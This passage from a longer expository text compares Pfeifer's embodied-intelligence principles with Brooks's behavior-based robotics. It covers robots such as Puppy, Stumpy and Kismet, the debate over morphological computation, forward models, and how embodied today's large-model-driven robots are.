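Fumiya Iida, an engineer in Pfeifer's laboratory, used a four-legged robot called Puppy to apply the idea to running. Running is difficult for a conventional controller because by the time it has measured an error and sent a correction, the foot may already have left the ground. Puppy's springs respond without waiting for a command. In the version that Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard describe, four motors at the shoulders and hips swing the legs back and forth in a regular rhythm. Each leg also has a joint with a spring and no motor. The battery rests on a flexible spine, where its weight helps balance the robot.

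The controller does not measure how the robot is tilted or whether a foot is on the ground. The only feedback is inside the motors, and each motor uses it to hold its assigned position. When someone puts Puppy down, it scrabbles at the floor for a few leg swings and then settles into a steady run in which all four feet are sometimes in the air. The delay between the front and hind legs sets its speed, which ranges from 20 to 50 centimeters per second. The feet have to slip a little, because the robot does not stabilize itself when there is too much friction.

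The springs make control simpler but also limit how the robot can move. A wheeled robot can speed up smoothly, whereas a robot like Puppy has to move in ways that suit its springs and weight. A similar robot from the same laboratory, with one motor per leg, had a few stable gaits, including a slow one with high hops and a faster one with low hops.

Puppy's body also affects what a controller could learn from its sensors. In work that Hoffmann and Pfeifer summarized in 2018, researchers gave the robot sensors for hip and knee angles and foot pressure. They sent random commands to the motors and measured how well each signal predicted the others a moment later. Each motor mostly affected its own hip, but the hind motors also affected the front knees, because movement travels through the body. When Puppy ran with a coordinated gait, the signals carried more information about one another than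 they did under random commands. A robot that learns to predict the results of its own movements therefore has more to learn from when those movements suit its body.

### Cheap design and ecological balance

Pfeifer generalized from examples like these in a set of design principles. According to the principle of cheap design, a robot is easier to build if it exploits the properties of its surroundings and of its interaction with them. "Cheap" here means simple more than inexpensive. Wheels, for example, exploit the flatness of floors.

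Pfeifer and Bongard take another example from the biologist Holk Cruse's research on walking insects. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of all the other legs on the ground bend or stretch at once. Sensors in those joints can detect the change, so the legs affect each other through the ground without a message from the brain. On Brooks's robot Genghis, by contrast, a shared machine had to add up the leg angles and send out corrections. Brooks cited Cruse's work in 1991 as a source of clues for building walking robots.

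Cheap design makes a robot depend on particular conditions, so it fails when they change. Pfeifer's remedy was redundancy, by which he meant parts that overlap in function but work in different ways. For example, a robot with a camera and touch sensors can still sense its surroundings in the dark, while a robot with ten cameras cannot.

The principle of ecological balance has two parts. One is that a robot's sensors, motors and controller should match each other in complexity for a given task. Pfeifer illustrated this in 1996 with the Khepera, a small robot with two motors and a few infrared sensors. To make it do something more interesting, such as navigating by landmarks, some researchers add a camera and a program to process the pictures. Pfeifer argued that this would gain them little. In his view, a robot forms categories by acting on things, and the Khepera can still only drive and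 turn, so the differences relevant to its actions are much the same as before. Adding a gripper along with the camera would help more, because the robot could then learn to distinguish what it can pick up from what it cannot.

The argument is more convincing for objects than for places. A robot that can only drive and turn may not need to tell a cup from a ball, but it benefits from seeing where it is. In Pfeifer and Bongard's own account, the desert ant stores a kind of snapshot of its nest's surroundings and finds its way back by moving so that its current view becomes more like the stored one. Any robot that can steer could do the same with a suitable camera. Pfeifer also gave no way of measuring whether sensors and motors match. He conceded that his principles might seem vague, but defended them as a guide to which experiments to try.

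The other part of ecological balance is how a designer divides a task among the body's shape, its materials, the controller and the environment. Pfeifer's example was the human arm. If you twist your right hand so that the palm faces right and then relax, the arm turns back by itself because muscles and tendons are elastic. A robot arm with stiff joints needs a command to make the same movement.

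Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a gripper, built by Brown and colleagues in 2010, that takes this division to an extreme. It is a bag of ground coffee on the end of a robot arm. The arm presses the bag onto an object, the coffee flows around it, and a pump sucks out the air so that the grains jam together and grip the object. The gripper can lift steel springs and raw eggs without sensors or information about their shape, but it could not pick up a thin disk.

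### Brooks's foreword

Brooks welcomed this emphasis on the body. In his foreword to *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, he writes that in Pfeifer and Bongard's view, the body is primary and the nervous system modulates what the body does instead of controlling it centrally. He thought this fitted evolutionary history better than the usual view, since early nervous systems must have been useful before they could control a whole body. He expected few objections to this view of walking, but called it "truly an affront" to modern thinking when applied to perception, and even more so when applied to thought.

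Brooks's foreword goes further than the two reasons he gave for embodiment in 1991, which did not depend on the body's shape. It does not establish that he had changed his own method, though, because people write forewords to recommend books.

Brooks also warned against describing intelligence as computation. In his lifetime people had compared the brain to a telephone exchange, a digital computer and a parallel computer, and in 2002 someone at a lecture asked him whether it could be like the World Wide Web. He pointed out that one can describe gravity as information passing between bodies, but that classical mechanics is more useful for calculating a planet's orbit. His warning also fits Pfeifer's term "morphological computation", although he did not apply it there.

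### Does a body compute?

Pfeifer used "morphological computation" for cases in which a robot's shape and materials perform functions that a designer would otherwise assign to the controller. In 2006 Pfeifer and colleagues admitted that nobody had found a serious way to measure it. As a crude start, they suggested working out how much computation a robot needs to move a leg forward under full control, and comparing that with the computation needed when the leg swings freely. The result depends on the controller chosen for comparison, so a less efficient controller makes the free leg appear to do more computation. Pfeifer and his colleagues also thought that the notion of computation might need fundamental rethinking.

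After one of Pfeifer's talks, Inman Harvey, a researcher in evolutionary robotics, told him that he agreed with everything in it but would call the phenomenon "morphological non-computation". Matej Hoffmann heard the story from Pfeifer and recounts it in *The body is not there to compute* (2025). Hoffmann had worked in Pfeifer's laboratory and written several papers with him, so he is not hostile to the research. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already argued against the term "morphological computation" in *What is morphological computation?* (2017).

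Hoffmann accepts that a well-designed body makes control simpler, which he and Müller call "morphology facilitating control". But he thinks the idea that a body takes over computation from the brain is only a metaphor. Nobody designed the passive walker to compute, and it walks by physics alone. If it computes, then so does every physical process, including a stone rolling downhill. Hoffmann argues that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to act robustly in the world without using much energy.

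Pfeifer had evidence that a body can compute in a stricter sense. He co-wrote a 2015 paper on physical reservoir computing with Kohei Nakajima, Helmut Hauser and Tao Li. In this technique, researchers feed in a signal by moving a soft or springy body, which bends and sways in complicated ways that depend on both current and earlier signals. Sensors record the movements, and a simple program calculates a weighted sum of the readings. The researchers train only the weights, not the body. Hauser, Nakajima and their colleagues showed that networks of masses and springs, and soft bodies resembling octopus arms, can reproduce the behavior of particular nonlinear mathematical systems in this way. Hoffmann does not dispute the results, but regards such devices as demonstrations rather than practical technology.

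That reply concerns their usefulness, which doesn't settle whether they compute. The experiments do refute the claim that no body can compute, but they don't show that a body computes when it walks or grasps. In a reservoir experiment, researchers choose a mathematical task in advance, encode its input as movement and decode the answer from the sensors, whereas nobody encodes or decodes anything when a passive walker goes down a slope. The reservoir procedure is much the same as Newell's formula for representation, which Pfeifer had quoted as an example of classical thinking.

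The fly's eye is a better case for Pfeifer's term than the walker. The spacing of its facets corrects the timing of signals before the fly's nervous system uses them, which neural circuits would otherwise have to do. Hoffmann himself accepts that the placement of an animal's sensors can process information before it reaches the brain.

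## Where do the two programs differ on control, higher thought and today's robots?

A robot that runs many behaviors at once needs a way to keep them from interfering with one another. Brooks wired this into the controller, where a higher layer can override a lower one. Pfeifer expected much of the coordination to come from the body and its surroundings. His principle of parallel, loosely coupled processes holds that intelligence emerges from many processes that run at the same time and often coordinate through the agent's physical interaction with the world.

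### Control with and without layers

Pfeifer and Bongard present this principle as a general way of interpreting Brooks's subsumption architecture, and do not criticize the original. They contrast loose coupling with a main program that calls a perception routine and waits for it to finish before planning. Brooks's layers do not wait for one another either, but the designer fixes their order of priority in advance. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) make this difference explicit in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, where they write that subsumption "adds a hierarchy" to the parallel processes.

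Pfeifer made it a principle that movements can be coordinated through their effects on the world, without a hierarchy. Brooks used this kind of coordination but didn't make it a principle. Pfeifer and Bongard's example is a person picking up a cup of coffee. The person looks at the cup, reaches for it, touches it and closes the fingers. Each movement changes what the eyes and skin sense next, so the brain has to do little extra work to keep the movements in step. Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert worked in much the same way, since its arm started to move when its wheels stopped.

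Pfeifer and Bongard also describe Stumpy, a robot that has several behaviors without any layers. Raja Dravid, Chandana Paul and Fumiya Iida built it in Zurich around 2000. It has wide, springy feet, a heavy upper body and only two motorized joints, one that tips the upper body from side to side and one that rotates it. Driving these joints in different ways lets Stumpy walk, hop, dance and turn on the spot. If the upper body is too light, Stumpy cannot lift its feet off the ground, and if the feet are stiff, it falls over or barely moves. A new ability usually requires a new layer in Brooks's method, whereas Stumpy needs only a new rhythm for the same two joints.

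Stumpy does not decide whether to walk or dance, however. In discussing what they call the value principle, Pfeifer and Bongard ask how a robot should make such decisions, and admit that they have no satisfactory answer. They distrust the usual engineering solution, in which a program lists the possible actions, evaluates them and picks one. They think such a program mostly reflects how its designers believe decisions should be made.

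They support this with an experiment on babies. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in hole A, then hides it in hole B while the baby watches. Babies aged seven to twelve months usually still reach for A. Most psychologists attributed the error to how babies think. Esther Thelen and colleagues, who included Pfeifer's co-author Christian Scheier, proposed in 2001 that it comes from the dynamics of reaching, which settle into a pattern over the first few trials. When the experimenters attached weights to the babies' arms or moved the babies from sitting to upright, they stopped making the error.

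The result is good evidence that what looks like a decision can depend on the weight of an arm. It helps less with Pfeifer and Bongard's own example of a household robot that must choose between playing with the children and taking the vacuum cleaner to be repaired. Brooks's fixed priorities do settle such conflicts, though crudely.

### What the robots were for

Pfeifer built robots mainly to find general principles of intelligence. He and Bongard write that they want to learn about intelligence, "and not so much to build technologically sophisticated robots." They also applied their principles to human memory, company management, and computers built into everyday objects. Robohub's *30 years of AI with Rolf Pfeifer* (2014), which announced his farewell lecture, calls him the intellectual father of the humanoid robot Roboy and credits him with starting the international ShanghAI Lectures.

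Brooks wanted to understand intelligence too, but he also sold robots. His summer 2026 blog post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that one company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Another, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids named Baxter and Sawyer to factories between 2012 and 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a Sawyer that shut down in an Oregon factory in late 2025 had 35,236 hours on its clock, the equivalent of four years of continuous operation.

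These aims lead to different standards of success. A passive walker that stops at the edge of a rug can still teach a researcher something about walking, but nobody could sell it. Commercial work also led Brooks towards the kind of solution Pfeifer recommended. Factory robots need a red button that cuts the power, and an arm that suddenly lost power could fall on someone. Rethink's engineers designed a circuit that used the current generated by the falling arm's motors as a strong brake, which worked with the power off and therefore without a controller.

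### From insects to Cog

David Kirsh made the best-known objection to Brooks in his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* He argued that even if robots can walk and avoid obstacles without a central model, it does not follow that adding more behaviors of the same kind will ever produce thought.

Pfeifer and Bongard openly disagreed with Brooks about whether robots had matched insects. They report that towards the mid-1990s he argued that robots had reached "insect-level intelligence" and that it was time to move on. They agreed that his six-legged robots walked impressively over uneven ground. But insects also handle objects with their legs and mouths, find their way across deserts, build complex housing, live in organized societies and care for their young, and robots could do little of this. Pfeifer and Bongard still found it understandable that Brooks wanted to work on something more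 exciting than insects.

Brooks responded to the scaling objection by building a humanoid robot. His group at MIT started work on Cog in 1992, aiming eventually for high-level cognition. The name referred to both cognition and the cogs of a machine, since Brooks expected intelligence to come from many simple processes working together. Pfeifer approved of Cog's balanced design, which was a reasonable starting point but did not show that the robot would learn to think.

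Cog never reached high-level cognition, and by Brooks's forecasts, no robot is close to it. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also doesn't expect one before 2050 that understands its own existence or that of humans as well as a six-year-old understands humans. The project was more successful as a starting point for other research. Brooks's group developed seven humanoid platforms, and some of his former postdocs launched an open-source project in Italy that has allowed laboratories around the world to build dozens of humanoids.

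Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT, came closest to what Brooks's supporters wanted. Pfeifer and Bongard describe it as a collection of fairly simple reflexes running in parallel. One turns the head towards loud noises, another follows slowly moving objects, and a third makes the robot look for something new after a while. Together, these reflexes can produce behavior that an observer would probably call polite. If a door opens noisily while someone is talking to Kismet, the robot turns to the door, follows the person who comes in, looks away after a while, and turns back when the first person speaks again.

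Pfeifer and Bongard take Kismet as a sign that reflexes may control more of human social life than people like to think. But they also mention that a sophisticated model of emotion lay behind its facial expressions, so reflexes do not explain everything Kismet did. Their own frame-of-reference argument also implies that Kismet's apparent social competence is weak evidence of how human social competence works.

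### Prediction and development

Pfeifer answered the scaling objection by arguing that thought has to develop out of a body's experience of acting. In 2018 he and Hoffmann accepted part of the objection, writing that purely reactive robots live in the "here-and-now" and can neither learn from experience nor predict what will happen, so they have "intrinsic limitations." This description suits Braitenberg's vehicles better than Brooks's map-building robot Toto. Still, Brooks had held that in many cases a robot could look again instead of predicting, whereas Pfeifer was now giving prediction a central role.

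Hoffmann and Pfeifer suggest that cognition may begin with forward models, which predict what the sensors will report after a movement. In symbols:

ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), m(t))

Here s(t) is the current sensor readings, m(t) is a copy of the command sent to the motors, and ŝ(t+1) is the readings the robot should get a moment later. The robot can improve f without a teacher by comparing each prediction with what its sensors then report. For example, it can learn that if its camera shows a cup in a certain position, a certain reach will end with the feel of the cup in its hand.

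Once f is good enough, the robot can test a command in the model before moving and drop it if the predicted result is bad. Daniel Dennett calls an animal that can do this a Popperian creature, after Karl Popper's remark that such an animal can let its hypotheses die in its place. A forward model might even have helped R1, the robot in Dennett's story of the wagon and the bomb. If R1 had often pulled loaded wagons, it could have predicted that the load would move with the wagon, without deriving this from a list of rules.

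Unlike the world models that Brooks attacked, a forward model predicts the robot's own sensations and depends on its particular body. If an engineer changes the shape of the arm, the same command no longer leads to a successful grasp, and the model has to adapt. Predicting the next hour is much harder than predicting the next moment, because a robot that feeds its predictions back into the model to look further ahead also feeds in their errors. Hoffmann and Pfeifer acknowledge that such predictions are still far from abstract models or symbolic reasoning.

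Pfeifer and Bongard traced the idea of a developing machine back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a program like a child's mind and educate it than to write one like an adult's mind directly. They wanted the developing machine to have a body as well. They also admitted that researchers had barely begun to explore the subject and that their chapter on development was in many ways speculative.

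Researchers still use the approach. In Verena Hafner's laboratory, humanoid robots start by moving their limbs seemingly at random, as babies do, according to Science of Intelligence, a research cluster in Berlin. Babies learn coordination and prediction this way. Whether a robot can progress from those skills to reasoning remains an open question.

### Luc Steels and the return of symbols

Luc Steels, who helped found the behavior-based approach, thought it had gone too far. In his essay for the 2007 volume edited by Lungarella and colleagues, he pointed out that robots such as Honda's Asimo had no symbolic intelligence of the kind that planning and conversation require. He concluded that embodiment and brain-like dynamics are not enough for cognition. He wrote that early AI had overemphasized symbols and that embodied AI, by ignoring them, was "throwing away the baby with the bathwater."

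Steels wanted robots to invent their own symbols rather than go back to ones a programmer had written. In his experiments with groups of robots, one robot picks out an object that both it and a second robot can see, finds a feature that distinguishes the object, and names it. If the second robot guesses the wrong object, both adjust their words or categories. After many such exchanges, the group shares a vocabulary. In some experiments, the robots' language also had grammatical structure.

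Steels's robots attach words to categories they form from their own sensing. This is a good reply to Pfeifer's "category error" argument that a programmer's symbols do not match the distinctions a robot makes for itself. But the experiments also relied on symbolic processing techniques from the 1960s and 1970s, so they don't show that symbol processing itself can arise from a body.

Steels also held that meanings change too much in conversation for a machine to acquire them statistically from language data. Large language models have since acquired language this way. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that these models succeeded without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need, and that this greatly surprised most researchers, including him.

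### How embodied are robots run by large models?

Engineers now use these models to control robots. Around 2022 they used a language model to plan a task in words, while other programs handled vision and movement. They soon replaced those programs with learned models, and then merged everything into vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to Smartotics (2026), which summarizes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, Pratt credits progress in humanoids more to AI that people can teach by demonstration than to better bodies. He also warns of a "humanoid hype bubble."

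Hoffmann and Patni call this approach "weakly embodied AI." They compare the models of 2022 to 2024 with a list of principles that they take mainly from Pfeifer's books:

| Principle | Hoffmann and Patni's assessment of robots run by large models |
|---|---|
| Behavior comes from the controller, body and environment together | The behavior is in the model, which has to stay in step with the world |
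| The body makes control simpler | Typical arms with two-finger grippers offer few useful dynamics, and the model ignores most details of the body |
| The shape and placement of sensors make perception simpler | The models need ordinary color images, so an uneven eye like a housefly's would not work with them |
| Movement makes perception easier | The models learn mostly from recordings and cannot explore |
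| Many loosely coupled processes run in parallel | A single loop connects sensors and motors, at a single speed |
| Sensors, motors and controller match in complexity | A gigantic model commands a simple body through a few coarse commands |

The robot-control model RT-X illustrates several of these points. It was trained on data from a collection of 60 datasets covering 22 types of robot, mostly arms. The model outputs seven numbers, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Each number can take only 256 values. The model sends them 3 to 10 times a second and takes no account of the forces between the robot and the objects it touches.

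One model can control different bodies, which seems to contradict Pfeifer's view that different bodies need different brains. This is possible because the model controls a gripper as if it were floating in space, and other software works out how the joints have to move. Hoffmann and Patni see a trade-off, because the more the model takes into account what is special about each body, the less the robots can learn from one another's data.

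Hoffmann and Patni explain their objection to recorded data with an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Kittens were raised in the dark and brought into the light in pairs. One walked around and pulled the other along in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. Later, only the kittens that had walked could place their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop, and blink at an approaching object. Hoffmann and Patni compare the passive kitten to a robot that learns while a person operates it by remote control.

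The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they mention themselves, the recordings usually contain the commands sent to the robot's motors, which the passive kitten never had. A robot can learn a forward model from these commands and the sensor readings, but it has no chance to try something the operator did not do or to find out how to recover from its own mistakes.

Newer robots have begun to learn from their own practice. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained its model π*0.6 on human corrections and on the results of robots practicing tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. Hoffmann and Patni's point about passive learning does not apply to a robot trained this way.

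The objection to a single slow loop is also weaker now. In February 2025 the humanoid robot company Figure announced Helix, a model made up of two networks. A large one interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a small one controls the upper body 200 times a second. Pfeifer had far more than two loops in mind, but these two do run at different speeds. The small network takes its direction from the large one, so the arrangement resembles Brooks's hierarchy more than Pfeifer's loose coupling.

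The principle of matching complexity fits today's robots least well. Pfeifer and Bongard argued that a simple two-wheeled vehicle that follows a light would gain nothing from a brain with 100 trillion connections. By the same reasoning, a two-finger gripper should gain little from a very large model. But Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that learning from demonstrations has enabled robots to fold towels and T-shirts with hands that do little more than open and close. The two-finger gripper dates from the mid-1960s, so the new abilities cannot come from a better hand.

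These results do little to refute the points about bodies and sensors. The robots use standard cameras, and nobody designed their arms so that the arms' physical properties would help with the folding. Whether this matters depends on the task, and folding towels doesn't require much precision. Holson estimates that such robots are precise to one to three centimeters.

### Brooks on touch and forces

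Brooks thinks handling objects as people do is a much harder problem, and that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data for it. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train their robots on videos of people doing everyday tasks, but video does not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see and her fingers move normally.

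Brooks also argues that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech recognition, image labeling and language models because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs, for example, rely on sound-processing methods that engineers had developed to make speech understandable over the telephone. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it somewhere else and play it back. This is a strong argument against training on video alone, but a weaker one against learning in general, since a robot with good touch sensors could collect its own data. Brooks himself praises an MIT device that records touch from a robot hand while a person controls its fingers.

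Brooks's other complaint is that most companies train a robot to map what it senses now directly to what it does now, which he thinks is too simple a connection for skilled hands. He suspects that people handling objects often follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. This complaint is the more surprising one because he became famous for connecting sensors to motors, though he had never rejected every kind of plan. He suggests that this one might take the form of a finite state machine, the kind of device he used to build Genghis.

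In the January 2026 post, Brooks returns to his 1991 distinction between situatedness and embodiment. He writes, in what he calls the post's most important sentence, that current training methods ignore or try to cancel out the robots' inertia and the forces on them, so that the robots become "just apps with legs and arms." Brooks now emphasizes the physics of the body more than he did in 1991, which brings him closer to Pfeifer. He also notes that soft suction cups have improved more than robot hands with fingers, because a cup changes shape to fit whatever it picks up and leaves less for the controller to do.

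Brooks's complaint fits robots that learn from video better than it fits the humanoids that dance and turn somersaults. A robot cannot land a somersault without taking its own inertia into account. Brooks objects that these robots have practiced for one particular floor and do not sense their surroundings as they move, but by his own definitions such a robot is still embodied, though not situated. He gives a nearly identical example, a robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself from spinning.

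Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In summer 2026 he added that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and dismissed the companies' videos as "humanoid theater" filmed on tidy sets. Physical Intelligence had partly done this in April 2025, when a robot run by its model π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but the robot moved on wheels and could not have climbed a step.
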